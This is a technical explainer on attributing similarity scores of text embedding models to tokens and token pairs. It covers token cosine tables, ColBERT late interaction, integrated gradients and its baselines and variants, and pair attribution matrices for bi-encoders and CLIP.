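Neither BERT nor GPT-2 was built to compare sentences. Xiao and colleagues found that contrastive training made the token vectors within a sentence more similar in the models they studied. Using 1,359 sentences from the STS benchmark, they computed the average cosine between each token's vector and the mean vector of its sentence, then subtracted the average for random tokens. The result was 0.834 in the last layer of all-mpnet-base-v2, far higher than in the same model before contrastive training.

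Xiao and colleagues also compared the vectors of the same word in different sentences. After training, the vectors for words such as "onion", "piano" and "guitar" were more alike across sentences, while those for "has", "is" and "with" were less alike. The researchers suggest that the vectors of function words change with the content words in the sentence. So a bright cell for "is" may reflect "piano", two positions away.

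If all the token vectors within each sentence pointed in the same direction, every cell in the table would equal the sentence cosine, so the table would add no information to the score. Real models don't reach this extreme, but recent work suggests that many have moved closer to it.

*Why Mean Pooling Works* (Hara, Kurita and colleagues, 2026) examines how often two texts have similar averages even though their token vectors are spread out differently. It scores each pair of texts as (1 − dμ) × dΣ, where dμ is the distance between the averages and dΣ is the distance between the spreads, both on a scale from 0 to 1. A high score means that averaging hides a large difference in spread. The mean score across 499,500 pairs of Wikipedia texts was 0.396 for BERT, compared with 0.029 for E5-base and 0.018 for GTE-base, two similarity models built on BERT.

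Hara and colleagues attribute the low scores to token vectors that lie close together within each text. This closeness helps the embedding, because averaging loses little, but it also means that a token table shows less. The pattern isn't universal, as all-MiniLM-L12-v2 scored 0.313, higher than the 0.242 of the model it came from.

The table can also highlight words that a model has learned to ignore. In *Explaining Text Similarity in Transformer Models*, Vasileiou and Eberle (2024) trained a model to count only matching nouns. The table still highlighted matching words of every kind, while a method that traces the score back through the layers did better.

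### When the embedding comes from one position

The scaled dot products add up exactly to the sentence cosine when the model averages its token vectors, but this doesn't generally hold for other pooling methods. With first-token pooling, u is a₁ and v is b₁, so the sentence cosine is the top left cell, where the two special markers meet. In the small example, the first tokens are both (2, 0), so the sentence cosine is 1. The scaled dot products still add up to 0.707 and the token cosines still average 0.5, but neither number is related to this model's score.

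The same is true of models that use the last position, such as the Qwen3 embedding models. Replacing the last-layer vectors of all the words with random numbers wouldn't change the cosine.

A table for such a model may still look convincing. Xiao and colleagues repeated part of their study with three common pooling methods and found that tokens in the same sentence converged with all three. The table for two similar sentences can therefore contain high values that the model never uses.

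### Models that score token matches

Some models do compute their score from a token table. In late-interaction models, the network encodes the two texts separately, as in a bi-encoder, but keeps every token vector and compares them at the end. The best-known example is ColBERT, a search model from 2020. With all vectors scaled to length 1, its score for a query q and a document d is

score(q, d) = Σᵢ maxⱼ qᵢ · dⱼ

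For each query token, the model finds the most similar document token and adds their cosine similarity to the total. BERTScore, a measure for judging machine translations, uses the same matching in both directions. According to Opitz and colleagues, it averages the similarities of the best matches for each text's tokens, then takes the harmonic mean of the two averages.

The token cosines from the small example, with rows (1, 1) and (0, 0), give different scores under these rules. ColBERT's score is 1 + 0 = 1 with the first text as the query, and 2 with the second, because both of its tokens have a perfect match. BERTScore combines averages of 0.5 and 1 into 0.67. Mean pooling gave 0.707 for the same vectors, so a table of token cosines explains a score only together with the rule the model applies to it.

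*A Replicability Study of XTR* (2026) notes that developers train ColBERT models much like single-vector models, but use the token-match score instead of the sentence cosine. The ColBERT loss therefore acts directly on the token matches shown in the table.

Only the highest similarity in each row counts toward the score. Edy, Conti and Macé (2026), in *Working Notes on Late Interaction Dynamics*, tested whether the ignored similarities held useful information, using 201 queries for which a ColBERT model had failed to rank the relevant document in the top ten. On average, the ignored similarities did not differ clearly between relevant and irrelevant documents, although they did on one dataset of arguments.

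*Semantic Search for Information Retrieval* (2025) explains that ColBERT pads queries with mask tokens, so some of the score can come from rows that don't correspond to any word the user typed. Standard scoring also gives every query token the same weight, whether it is "pollen" or "the". *SmallReason-ColBERT* (2026) adds a 129-parameter component that learns how much weight to give each query token.

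In *FGR-ColBERT*, Jarolím and Fajčík (2026) tested whether such matches pick out the passages that people consider relevant. They reversed the usual matching and scored each document token by its best match in the query. Three annotators marked the relevant parts of documents in 140 query–document pairs. The paper measured agreement with F1, which combines the share of selected tokens that people had marked with the share of marked tokens that the model selected. Ordinary ColBERT scored 51.67 out of 100.

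The researchers then trained a version on relevant passages that a larger language model, Gemma 2, had marked. Its F1 rose to 64.51, while the share of queries with a relevant document in the top 50 fell only from 98% to 97.1%. So two models can find documents about equally well but highlight different words. Jarolím and Fajčík call their measure plausibility, and the higher F1 doesn't show that the new token scores are more faithful. The new version also tends to mark something in every document, because its token-level training used only relevant documents.

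Even in ColBERT, the table is computed from vectors that already contain context. Opitz and colleagues warn that aligning token embeddings is not the same as aligning the input tokens, and that inspecting such alignments can mislead. Edy and colleagues note that when attention runs in both directions, adding text to a document changes the vectors of all the tokens before it. Deleting a word can also weaken a match elsewhere, even if none of the row maxima were in that word's column.

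## How do integrated gradients score the tokens of one sentence?

Token tables compare last-layer vectors, in which attention has already mixed each word with its neighbours. Integrated gradients use the input vectors, before any mixing, and measure how changes in them affect the final score through all the layers. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) introduced the method for neural networks in general and tried it on images, molecules, questions and translations.

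### Why the slope at the input misleads

A simpler attribution multiplies each input number by the slope of the output at that point. This works for a linear model such as f(x, y) = 3x + 2y. At x = 1 and y = 2, it gives 3 to x and 4 to y, which add up to the output of 7.

However, a neural network's output can saturate, meaning that it stops changing as an input increases. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x), which rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and then stays there. At x = 2 the slope is 0, so a score based on the slope would also be 0, even though lowering x to 0 would reduce the output from 1 to 0.

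Cosine similarity has a related problem: making an embedding longer or shorter doesn't change its cosine with another embedding, so the slope along the embedding's own direction is always zero. In the small example from the previous section, "cook" has the input vector (4, 0) and "is" has (0, 1). The model averages them to (2, 0.5), which has a cosine of 0.97 with the other sentence's embedding, (1, 0). For both tokens, the slope is 0.014 in the first dimension and −0.057 in the second. Multiplying by the inputs gives 4 × 0.014 ≈ 0.057 for "cook" and 1 × −0.057 = −0.057 for "is". These scores add up to zero, although the cosine is 0.97. In a real transformer, the total isn't exactly zero because the layers aren't linear, but it still may not be close to the cosine.

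### Adding up slopes along a path

Integrated gradients use slopes from many points between the real input x and a reference input x′, also called a baseline, that is meant to carry no information. The points lie on the straight line x′ + α(x − x′), where α runs from 0 to 1. At α = 0.5, every token's vector is halfway between the reference vector and its real value. By the chain rule, the output F changes along this line at the rate

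dF/dα = Σᵢ (xᵢ − xᵢ′) × ∂F/∂xᵢ

Each term belongs to one input number. Adding up a single term over the whole path gives that number's attribution:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − xᵢ′) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

An input's attribution is the change in that input multiplied by the average slope along the path. In the saturation example, x goes from 0 to 2. The slope is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second half, so the average is 0.5 and the attribution is 2 × 0.5 = 1, which is the full change in the output.

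Integrated gradients also gives different scores from multiplying each input by its slope when the function is a product. For f = x₁x₂ at (1, 1) with a reference of (0, 0), the path runs through the points (α, α). The slope with respect to x₁ is x₂, which equals α at each point, and α averages 0.5 from 0 to 1. Each input therefore gets 0.5, and the total of 1 matches the output. Multiplying each input by its slope at (1, 1) would give each a score of 1, for a total of twice the output.

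A computer replaces the integral with a sum over m evenly spaced points:

IGᵢ ≈ (xᵢ − xᵢ′) × (1/m) Σₖ ∂F(x′ + (k/m)(x − x′))/∂xᵢ, for k from 1 to m

For x₁x₂, ten steps give 0.55 per input and a hundred steps give 0.505. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps were usually enough to approximate the integral within 5%, but they used 100 to 1,000 for a translation model whose output changed less smoothly.

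The formula gives a value for every number in a token's input vector. Adding these values up gives one score for the token:

score(t) = Σ_d IG_{t,d}, for all dimensions d of token t's input vector

### What the scores guarantee

The most important property of integrated gradients is completeness. The attributions add up to the difference between the output for the real input and the output for the reference:

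Σᵢ IGᵢ = F(x) − F(x′)

Completeness follows from the derivation, because adding up a rate of change over the whole path gives the total change. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) points out that this property gives the size and sign of a score a definite meaning. The token scores add up to the difference between the sentence pair's cosine and the reference's cosine with the same second sentence. If those cosines are 0.82 and 0.10, the scores add up to 0.72.

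Sundararajan and colleagues list several other properties, which they call axioms:

- **Sensitivity:** If the input and the reference differ in only one number and the outputs differ, that number gets a non-zero score. A number that the function doesn't depend on gets zero.
- **Implementation invariance:** Two networks that give the same output for every possible input get the same attributions, however their internal calculations differ.
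- **Linearity:** If a model's output is a weighted sum of two other models' outputs, its attributions are the same weighted sum of theirs.
- **Symmetry:** If swapping two inputs never changes the function, and they have the same value in both the input and the reference, they get the same score.

Integrated gradients use a straight path to preserve symmetry. Other paths also satisfy completeness, but they can break symmetry. For x₁x₂, raising x₁ to 1 first and then x₂ gives 0 to x₁ and 1 to x₂, although both play the same role in the function. Sundararajan and colleagues prove that the straight line is the only single path that preserves symmetry for every function.

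Averaging over several paths can also preserve symmetry, and can give different scores. For min(x₁, x₂) at (1, 3) with a reference of zero, integrated gradients give the whole output of 1 to x₁, because x₁ is smaller all along the path. Changing the inputs one at a time and averaging over both orders gives 0.5 to each. Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledge that the choice between these answers is somewhat subjective. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) adds that the uniqueness proofs fix the class of methods and the path in advance. The axioms also don't determine which reference to use.

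### Applying the method to a sentence pair

A similarity score depends on two texts, but the formula needs a function of one input. The usual solution is to hold sentence B fixed and treat the cosine as a function of sentence A alone:

F(A) = cos(e(A), e(B))

where e is the encoder. The calculation then has six steps:

1. Compute the embedding of B and store it.
2. Make a reference for A by replacing the input vectors of its ordinary tokens, usually leaving special markers in place.
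3. At each of m points between the reference and A, run the encoder, compute the cosine with the stored embedding, and compute its slope with respect to every input number.
4. Average the slopes over the m points, multiply them by the distances from the reference, and add up the results for each token.
5. Check that the scores add up to the cosine for A minus the cosine for the reference. If they don't, use more points.
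6. Swap the sentences and repeat, to get scores for the tokens of B.

In the small example, suppose the reference vector for each token is (0, 0.5). The reference embedding is then also (0, 0.5), which is at right angles to the other sentence's embedding, so the path starts at a cosine of 0. The integral gives 1.06 for "cook" and −0.09 for "is", which add up to 0.97. The exact sum over last-layer vectors instead gave each word half of the cosine.

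A negative score means that, on balance, moving the token from the reference to its real value lowered the similarity. Here "is" turns the embedding away from the other sentence's direction. The word may still matter for the meaning of the sentence, and deleting it wouldn't necessarily raise the cosine, because the scores don't generally measure the effect of deletion. For example, if the output is x₁x₂ and both inputs move from 0 to 1, each input gets a score of 0.5, but setting either one back to 0 removes the entire output.

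The two runs can have different totals. The path for the first sentence starts at a cosine of 0, so its tokens' scores add up to 0.97. With the same reference vector in place of the other sentence's single token, the path starts at 0.24, so that token scores 0.97 − 0.24 = 0.73.

### What should count as no information?

For images, a black picture is a common reference. Text has no obvious equivalent, and each candidate compares the word with something different:

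- **Zero:** The reference is a vector of zeros, which isn't the vector of any real word. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend it because training tends to give unimportant words short vectors, so a vector of length zero is the extreme case of unimportance.
- **Padding:** This is the filler token that software adds to make texts equally long. It compares the word with an empty position.
- **Mask:** Models such as BERT learn by filling in words hidden behind a mask token. It compares the word with an unspecified word in the same place.
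- **Unknown:** Some models have a token for text that their vocabulary can't represent. It compares the word with one that the model can't identify.

The choice of reference can change the scores considerably. If the reference vector in the small example is (0, 1), it equals the vector for "is". That token's vector then doesn't change along the path, so "is" gets exactly 0 and "cook" gets the full 0.97. A zero reference doesn't work in this example, because a vector of length zero has no direction and therefore no cosine. Real encoders usually avoid this problem because they add position information and other constants, but the cosine for their reference can be well above zero.

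Enguehard (2023), in *Sequential Integrated Gradients*, makes a similar argument against padding. Models don't learn a meaning for the padding token, so its vector might happen to lie close to some words and far from others. The mask token, by contrast, has stood in for all kinds of words during training. In tests of DistilBERT, a small language model, on film reviews, removing the 20% of words with the highest scores lowered the predicted probability by an average of 0.251 when the reference was padding and 0.445 when it was the mask. However, the comparison isn't fully controlled. Multiplying inputs by their slopes uses no reference, but its results for some models also differed between the two sets of tests.

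*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) also uses the mask as the reference, for a model trained on masked text. It argues that models trained to predict the next token have no such reference, because they never learned to treat zeros or padding as missing information. This affects the many newer embedding models built from next-token predictors.

In *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations*, Randl, Rocchietti and colleagues (2026) tested all four references on two bi-encoders for search, DRAGON and Arctic Embed 2. They took 200 queries with five random passages each and hid the tokens of each passage one by one, once starting with the highest scores and once starting with the lowest. If the scores are faithful, the similarity should change early in the first case and late in the second. They measured the area between the two similarity curves,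 which is about 0 for random scores and can't exceed 1.

| Reference | DRAGON | Arctic Embed 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.45 | 0.68 |
| Padding | 0.41 | 0.67 |
| Mask | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Unknown | 0.50 | 0.73 |

The unknown token was the best reference for both models, while the mask was the worst for Arctic Embed 2. Enguehard's preference for the mask, which came from models that classify film reviews, therefore doesn't hold for every encoder. Randl and colleagues attribute the padding reference to the original 2017 paper, but that paper recommends zeros.

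### Paths designed for text

Most points on a straight line between two word vectors don't correspond to any word. *Jacobian Scopes* (2026) reports that integrated gradients perform poorly on large language models and suggests that the method can work when the points along the path resemble real inputs.

*Discretized Integrated Gradients for Explaining Language Models* (Sanyal and Ren, 2021) bends the path so that it passes near real words. Starting from the word, the method picks a nearby word from the vocabulary and adjusts its vector so that every coordinate lies between the starting word and the reference. It then repeats this from the adjusted vector. The scores still satisfy completeness. On DistilBERT, the average distance from a point on the path to the nearest real word fell from 0.344 to 0.229. The method beat the straight path in eight of nine combinations of models and film-review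 datasets. *Uniform Discretized Integrated Gradients* (2024) describes a variant that spaces the points evenly before moving them towards real words.

The advantage seems to depend on the reference. Sanyal and Ren used padding, but when Enguehard repeated the comparison with the mask token, the straight path did better.

Enguehard's method, sequential integrated gradients, moves one word at a time and leaves the rest of the sentence intact. In standard integrated gradients, all the words move together, so the intermediate sentences can mean something different from the original. The sequential method outperformed the others in most of Enguehard's tests, but it is slow because it needs a separate path for each word. It took about five days to process 2,000 long film reviews on BERT.

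Its scores satisfy completeness only for each word separately. A word's values add up to F(x) − F(x with that word masked), so the scores of all the words together needn't match the total change. For x₁x₂, each input gets 1, so the scores again add up to twice the output. The integral is therefore unnecessary if one only wants a score per word. Apart from a final rescaling, that score equals the change from masking the word alone, which takes one run of the model on the full sentence and one on each masked version. This may help explain why the method does well in tests that mask the highest-scored words.

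### Uses on search models

In search, sentence A is a query and B is a document, or the other way round. Yüksel and Kamps (2025), in *Interpretability Analysis of Domain Adapted Dense Retrievers*, used integrated gradients to study how a search model changes when developers adapt it to a new field. The models were versions of DistilBERT that average their token vectors and compare texts by dot product. Developers adapted the models using questions that a language model wrote for documents in the new field, along with a cross-encoder's ratings of how well each question matched a document. This raised the ranking score from 0.267 to 0.368 for finance documents and from 0.651 to 0.716 for COVID-19 documents, on a scale from 0 to 1.

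Yüksel and Kamps replaced the query with padding and kept the document, then did the reverse. To explain a whole ranking, they added up each word's scores over the top 25 documents. For a question about gold as a hedge against inflation, the words with high positive totals included "is" and "french" before adaptation, and "hedge" and "gold" after it. In the COVID-19 data, the total score of the words in a document's title changed from negative to positive after adaptation. Each document began with its title during adaptation, so the model may have learned to rely on titles.

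These results are suggestive but weak, because the researchers examined a small sample of queries by eye and didn't test whether removing the highlighted words changed the similarity. Differences between documents are also lost in the totals. Before adaptation, for example, "gold" contributed positively in one query–document pair but was among the negative words for the ranking.

Randl and colleagues used integrated gradients in RAG-E, a set of tools for checking systems in which a language model answers questions from retrieved passages. RAG-E scores the query with the document held fixed, and each document with the query held fixed. It uses dot products, with the unknown token as the reference. In the same test of hiding tokens, multiplying inputs by their gradients scored only 0.10 on DRAGON and 0.23 on Arctic Embed 2, far below integrated gradients. The plain gradient scored 0.21 on DRAGON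 and −0.18 on Arctic Embed 2, the latter worse than random. The researchers ran this test only on documents, because hiding one word of a short query can change its whole meaning, and they assume the results also hold for queries.

They also varied the number of steps, this time with padding as the reference. For documents in Arctic Embed 2, ten steps recovered 77% of the difference between the real score and the reference score, and 100 steps recovered 98%, but the hiding test result rose only from 0.65 to 0.67. A calculation can therefore be far from the correct total and still rank the tokens in nearly the same order.

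Nouns and names made up more than 70% of the highest-scored words for Arctic Embed 2 and about half for DRAGON. Randl and colleagues conclude that both models still rely heavily on matching keywords. For example, in a query about the author of "And did those feet in ancient time", a poem by William Blake, the high-scoring tokens were "ancient time" and punctuation. The search returned passages about Egyptian pharaohs that cite books with "Ancient Times" in the title.

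The broader evidence for keyword matching is uneven. In a dataset of questions about people, films and other Wikipedia subjects, 99% of query words were among the top-scoring half of document tokens for DRAGON, but only 30% for Arctic Embed 2. Wikipedia passages also contain many names, so nouns would make up a large share of the highest-scored words even if the model scored nouns no higher than other words.

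Words with low scores can still matter to a search. In *Improving Neural Retrieval with Attribution-Guided Query Rewriting*, Garouani and Mothe (2026) averaged each query token's scores over the five documents that a search model ranked highest. In "What is actually in chicken nuggets?", "nuggets" got 0.648, "chicken" got 0.217 and no other word got more than 0.018. They then searched with only the tokens that had above-average scores. On a collection of scientific papers, the ranking quality of one search model, SPLADE, fell from 0.677 to 0.309. When a language model rewrote the full query with the scores as hints, the quality rose to 0.696, compared with 0.660 for rewriting without them. A word may add little to the scores of documents the model has already found but still help to rank the right document first.

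*Is Reasoning Always Useful?* (2026) studies an embedding model that writes out its reasoning before it embeds a query, and uses integrated gradients to estimate how much the reasoning tokens contribute. The paper notes that these scores don't establish that changing a token would change what the model retrieves.

### Scoring parts of a cross-encoder

*How BERT-based Cross-Encoders Model Relevance in Information Retrieval?* (Vast, Van Cooten and colleagues, 2026) uses a version of integrated gradients to score parts of the network instead of words. These parts are attention heads, which move information between tokens, and neurons in the layers between them. To score a part, the method multiplies how fast the part's activity changes by how strongly the output responds to that activity, then adds up these products along the path from a padding reference to the input.

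The researchers studied three cross-encoders on ten collections of queries and documents. They gave each model a query q with a relevant passage d⁺ and a non-relevant one d⁻, and attributed the function

σ(z(q, d⁺) − z(q, d⁻))

where z is the model's relevance score and σ squeezes the difference into the range from 0 to 1. This targets the parts that help the model tell the two passages apart, rather than parts that raise the score of any passage.

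The results suggest that the models work in stages. In the early and middle layers, they add context to each query and document token, both from its own text and from the other text. Some attention heads match identical words, and others in later layers match words with related meanings. Information about relevance then gathers in the query tokens, and in the last few layers it moves to the special first token, from which the model computes its score.

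To check this account, Vast and colleagues blocked the flow of information between parts of the input and measured how much the rankings worsened. They trained masks that removed as many connections as possible without changing the predictions much. They also compared their scores with earlier work that had identified matching heads in one of the models, MiniLM, by intervening in its calculations. Eight of their ten highest-scoring heads were among those the earlier work had identified.

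The checks also led the researchers to conclude that the method doesn't always pick out the parts that matter. In the two larger models, it gave high scores to heads that sent information to the separator tokens between the texts. But the neurons at those positions had low scores, and blocking experiments suggested that the separators carried little information about relevance. The researchers think these tokens mainly absorb attention that would otherwise go elsewhere. They also can't explain what a negative score means for a neuron.

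### No record of which words matched

Sundararajan and colleagues used integrated gradients to match words in a translation. When a model translated "good morning ladies and gentlemen" into German, the output "und" depended mostly on "and", and "Morgen" mostly on "morning". The researchers could match the words because the translation model has a separate output for each German word, which they could attribute to the English words, whereas a similarity model has only one output for the whole sentence pair.

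In a bi-encoder, the scores for sentence A depend on sentence B only through B's embedding. If that embedding is the average of B's last-layer token vectors, a sentence with vectors (1, 0) and (1, 0) has the same embedding as one with (2, 1) and (0, −1). Each token in A gets the same score whichever of these sentences is B, so the scores can't show which token in B was responsible for the similarity.

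Swapping the sentences gives a second list of scores, but the two lists don't show which tokens the model matched with each other. Suppose "dog" and "kitten" in an English sentence each score 0.4, and so do "Hund" and "Katze" in a German one. These scores could result whether the model matched "dog" with "Hund" and "kitten" with "Katze", or "dog" with "Katze" and "kitten" with "Hund". Telling these cases apart requires a score for each pair of tokens.

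## How can the score be divided among pairs of tokens?

In the dog and kitten example, each token's score is only the total of its row or column in a table of pair scores, and both ways of matching the words give the same totals.

*An Attribution Method for Siamese Encoders* (Möller, Nikolaev and Padó, 2023) extends integrated gradients to produce a pair attribution matrix, which has a score for each pair of tokens, one from each sentence.

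### What the two sentences produce together

Integrated gradients divide up the difference between the output for the real input and the output for a reference. A similarity model has two inputs, a and b, each with its own reference, a′ and b′. Möller and colleagues therefore start from four outputs:

f(a, b) − f(a′, b) − f(a, b′) + f(a′, b′)

The difference f(a, b) − f(a′, b) is the effect of replacing A's reference with the real sentence A when the other sentence is B. Subtracting f(a, b′) − f(a′, b′) removes the effect that the same replacement has when B's reference is used instead of B. The remainder depends on having both real sentences.

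With x = 2 and y = 3 again, and references of 0, the four terms for f(x, y) = x + y sum to 5 − 3 − 2 + 0 = 0, because each input contributes the same amount whatever the other one is. For f(x, y) = xy, they sum to 6 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 6, so the whole output comes from the combination of the two inputs.

### From a double integral to two integrated Jacobians

A difference between two outputs equals the integral of the slope between them. Applying this once for each sentence turns the four terms into a double integral:

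Σᵢ Σⱼ ∫∫ ∂²f(x, y)/∂xᵢ∂yⱼ dxᵢ dyⱼ

x runs from a′ to a, and y runs from b′ to b. The index i is for one input number in sentence A, and j is for one in sentence B. The mixed second derivative measures how fast the slope in xᵢ changes as yⱼ changes. For example, it is 0 for x + y and 1 for xy.

This formula holds for any smooth model with two inputs. A bi-encoder allows a large simplification, because its score is a sum of products over the embedding dimensions k:

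f(x, y) = Σₖ eₖ(x) eₖ(y)

Since eₖ(x) doesn't depend on y and eₖ(y) doesn't depend on x, the mixed derivative is also a sum of products:

∂²f/∂xᵢ∂yⱼ = Σₖ ∂eₖ(x)/∂xᵢ × ∂eₖ(y)/∂yⱼ

Each factor involves only one sentence, so the double integral splits into two ordinary integrals. Both follow a straight line from the reference to the real input, as in integrated gradients. For sentence A, the average slope along the line is

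Jᴬₖᵢ = ∫₀¹ ∂eₖ(a′ + α(a − a′))/∂xᵢ dα

A Jacobian is a table of slopes with a row for each output number and a column for each input number. Möller and colleagues call the averaged table an integrated Jacobian. In practice, a computer averages the slopes at N evenly spaced points. With Jᴮ for the same table in sentence B, the score for a pair of input numbers is

Pᵢⱼ = (aᵢ − aᵢ′) × (Σₖ Jᴬₖᵢ Jᴮₖⱼ) × (bⱼ − bⱼ′)

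All the values of P add up to the four-term difference, apart from the error of replacing the integrals with sums.

### One score for each pair of tokens

This table is far too large to read. If a model has 768 numbers per token, the two cooking sentences have 3,840 and 4,608 input numbers, which make almost 17.7 million pairs. Because the scores are additive, summing the entries for each pair of tokens reduces the table to five rows and six columns.

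There is another way to see what the 30 remaining numbers are. An integrated Jacobian amounts to running integrated gradients separately for every dimension of the embedding. Each token then has 768 scores instead of one, and these form a vector:

c(s) = Σᵢ (aᵢ − aᵢ′) Jᴬᵢ, for all input numbers i of token s

where Jᴬᵢ is the column of the table for input number i. The vector c(s) is the token's share of the sentence embedding, and the shares of all the tokens add up to e(a) − e(a′). The score of a token pair is the dot product of the two tokens' shares. It is positive if both tokens move their sentences' embeddings in similar directions and negative if they move them in opposing ones.

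The pair scores don't depend on the choice of axes, because rotating the embedding space doesn't change the dot product of two shares. Rotation does change how much each dimension contributes to the cosine, as the cooking example showed.

### "Not good" against "bad"

An invented encoder with a single output number shows the whole calculation. Its inputs are three numbers that record whether the words "good", "bad" and "not" are present, and its embedding is

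e = (good − bad)(1 − 2 × not)

"Good" has an embedding of 1 and "bad" has an embedding of −1. Adding "not" flips the sign, so "not good" also has an embedding of −1. The dot product of "not good" and "bad" is (−1) × (−1) = 1. The reference input sets every word to zero, and its embedding is 0.

On the path to "not good", the inputs for "not" and "good" both equal α. The slope for "good" is 1 − 2α, and the slope for "not" is −2α. For the other text, only "bad" changes, and its slope is always −1.

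| Word | Slope along the path | Average slope | Share of the embedding |
|---|---|---|---|
| not | −2α | −1 | −1 |
| good | 1 − 2α | 0 | 0 |
| bad | −1 | −1 | −1 |

The score for the pair "not" and "bad" is (−1) × (−1) = 1, and the score for "good" and "bad" is 0 × (−1) = 0. The two scores add up to the model's output of 1.

The word "good" matters even though it scores 0, because without it the embedding would be 0 and so would the score. On the first half of the path, increasing "good" moves the embedding away from that of "bad", but on the second half the negation is strong enough to reverse this, and the two effects cancel. If the other text is "good" instead of "bad", the pair "not" and "good" scores −1, while "good", which both texts share, still scores 0.

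The matrix has no cell for the effect of "not" on "good", since both words are in the same sentence. That effect appears only in the scores that each word gets with "bad".

Möller and colleagues give a similar example from a real model, in which two sentences about coffee have a similarity score of 0.82. The matrix links "not" and "good" in one sentence with "bad" in the other, and "coffee" with "coffee". However, its rows and columns represent token vectors after the model's ninth layer, and by then attention may already have mixed "not" into the vector for "good", which can't happen in the invented encoder.

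### How the matrix relates to the simpler methods

Adding up a row of the matrix gives one score for a token in sentence A. All the entries in the row contain the same share c(s), and the shares of B's tokens add up to e(b) − e(b′). The row sum is therefore

c(s) · e(b) − c(s) · e(b′)

When B is held fixed and the output is the dot product, integrated gradients give token s the score c(s) · e(b). If the reference has an embedding of zero, the other term is zero and the row sums equal these scores. In the example, the rows for "not" and "good" sum to 1 and 0, and integrated gradients give the same scores because the output is −e(A) when "bad" is held fixed.

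Likewise, the column sums are the scores of B's tokens with A held fixed. The two lists of scores have the same total, which was not true of the two runs with the cosine.

The table of last-layer dot products is also a special case. The path doesn't have to begin at the input vectors. It can begin at the output of any layer, running from the vectors that the reference has there to those of the real sentence. In a model with mean pooling, only the averaging remains after the last layer. The slopes are then constant, and the share of token s among m tokens is its last-layer vector minus the reference's vector at that position, divided by m. For a sentence B with n tokens, the pair score is

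P(s, t) = (aₛ − aₛ′) · (bₜ − bₜ′) / (m n)

where the vectors are now those after the last layer. This is the exact sum for mean pooling from before, without the division by the embeddings' lengths and with each vector measured from the reference.

The choice of layer can change how the score is divided between words. In the earlier example, "cook" was (4, 0), "is" was (0, 1), and the model's only layer turned both into (2, 0.5). With a zero reference, the dot product with the other sentence's embedding, (1, 0), is 2. Starting from the last layer assigns 1 to each word's pair. Starting from the input assigns the full 2 to the pair with "cook" and 0 to the pair with "is", which matches the effect of setting either word's input to zero.

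### Different encoders, and models that read both texts together

The two encoders must work independently but can be different. *Explaining Caption-Image Interactions in CLIP models with Second-Order Attributions* (Moeller, Tilli and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up by the same lead author, applies the method to CLIP, a family of bi-encoders first built by OpenAI that match images with captions. The derivation is the same when one encoder takes images and the other takes text. The image reference is a black picture, and the text reference is a row of padding tokens.

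The result has a score for each pair of a caption token and an image patch, which is a small square of the image. For a chosen phrase, adding up its tokens' scores for each patch gives values that can be shown as a picture.

*Off-the-Shelf Language-Vision Encoders Predict Human Gaze Preferences in Visual World Experiments* (Shankar, von der Malsburg and Padó, 2026) uses the same additivity to follow a sentence word by word. It computes the scores once for each complete sentence, then sums them over longer and longer beginnings, such as "the boy" and "the boy will eat". This works because later words can't affect the representations of earlier ones in CLIP's text encoder.

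The final comparison can also take another form. *An attribution method for classification tasks in Siamese models* (2024), a thesis from the University of Stuttgart, adapts the method to models that sort sentence pairs into logical relations. These models compare the embeddings with a bilinear similarity, e(a)ᵀ W e(b), where W is a matrix of weights. The score is still a sum of products with one factor from each sentence, so the integrals still separate.

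In a cross-encoder, the mixed derivative doesn't separate into one factor for each text. The layers mix the two texts, so the slope for a word in A depends on B from the start. Suppose the output is 1/(1 + x + y), where x comes from A and y from B. Its mixed derivative is 2/(1 + x + y)³, which can't be written as a function of x times a function of y. Moeller and colleagues note that their derivation relies on strict independence at this step.

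The four-term difference still exists for such a model. When x and y both go from 0 to 1, it is 1/3 − 1/2 − 1/2 + 1 = 1/3. But dividing it among pairs of inputs would require second derivatives at combinations of points on the two paths. With 50 points per sentence, there are 2,500 combinations, whereas a bi-encoder needs only 100 points in total.

*Higher-Order Feature Attribution* (2025) describes a more general approach that treats all the inputs as one list and applies integrated gradients twice. Its formula matches the existing integrated Hessians method and keeps the mixed second derivative inside a double integral. The approach could be used on a cross-encoder, but its scores have a different meaning from those of the four-term method. For xy at x = 2 and y = 3, it assigns 1.5 to x with y, 1.5 to y with x, and 1.5 to each input with itself, while the four-term method assigns the full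 6 to the pair.

### Changing the model so that the scores add up

The pair scores always add up to the four-term difference, but a user wants them to add up to the similarity score. That requires the three terms that contain a reference to be zero. In an ordinary model they aren't zero. For example, the cosine between two identical references is 1.

Finding a text with an embedding of exactly zero isn't easy. Möller and colleagues instead chose a row of padding tokens as long as the sentence and subtracted its embedding from the sentence's own:

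e(c) = e_original(c) − e_original(c′)

The reference then has an embedding of zero by definition, and its dot product with anything is zero.

The researchers then had to replace cosine similarity with the dot product, because cosine similarity is undefined for a vector of length zero. As a result, a sentence compared with itself may no longer score 1.

Shifting the embeddings changes the similarity scores. Suppose two sentences have the embeddings (3, 1) and (1, 3), with a dot product of 6 and a cosine of 0.6. Subtracting a reference embedding of (1, 1) gives (2, 0) and (0, 2), whose dot product and cosine are both 0. The model therefore has to learn to produce good scores from the shifted embeddings.

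Möller and colleagues trained five models on the rated sentence pairs of the STS benchmark, once with both changes and once in the standard way with the cosine. Two of the models, all-mpnet-base-v2 and all-distilroberta-v1, had already been trained for sentence similarity, and the other three were general language models. The table gives the rank correlation with human ratings, multiplied by 100:

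| Starting model | Changed model, cosine | Changed model, dot product | Standard model, cosine | Standard model, dot product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| all-mpnet-base-v2 | 85.9 | 82.6 | 87.6 | 83.9 |
| all-distilroberta-v1 | 85.7 | 80.7 | 86.3 | 77.4 |
| MPNet | 85.1 | 80.4 | 86.3 | 84.2 |
| DistilRoBERTa | 80.4 | 73.4 | 84.6 | 76.2 |
| RoBERTa | 77.7 | 68.8 | 86.1 | 68.8 |

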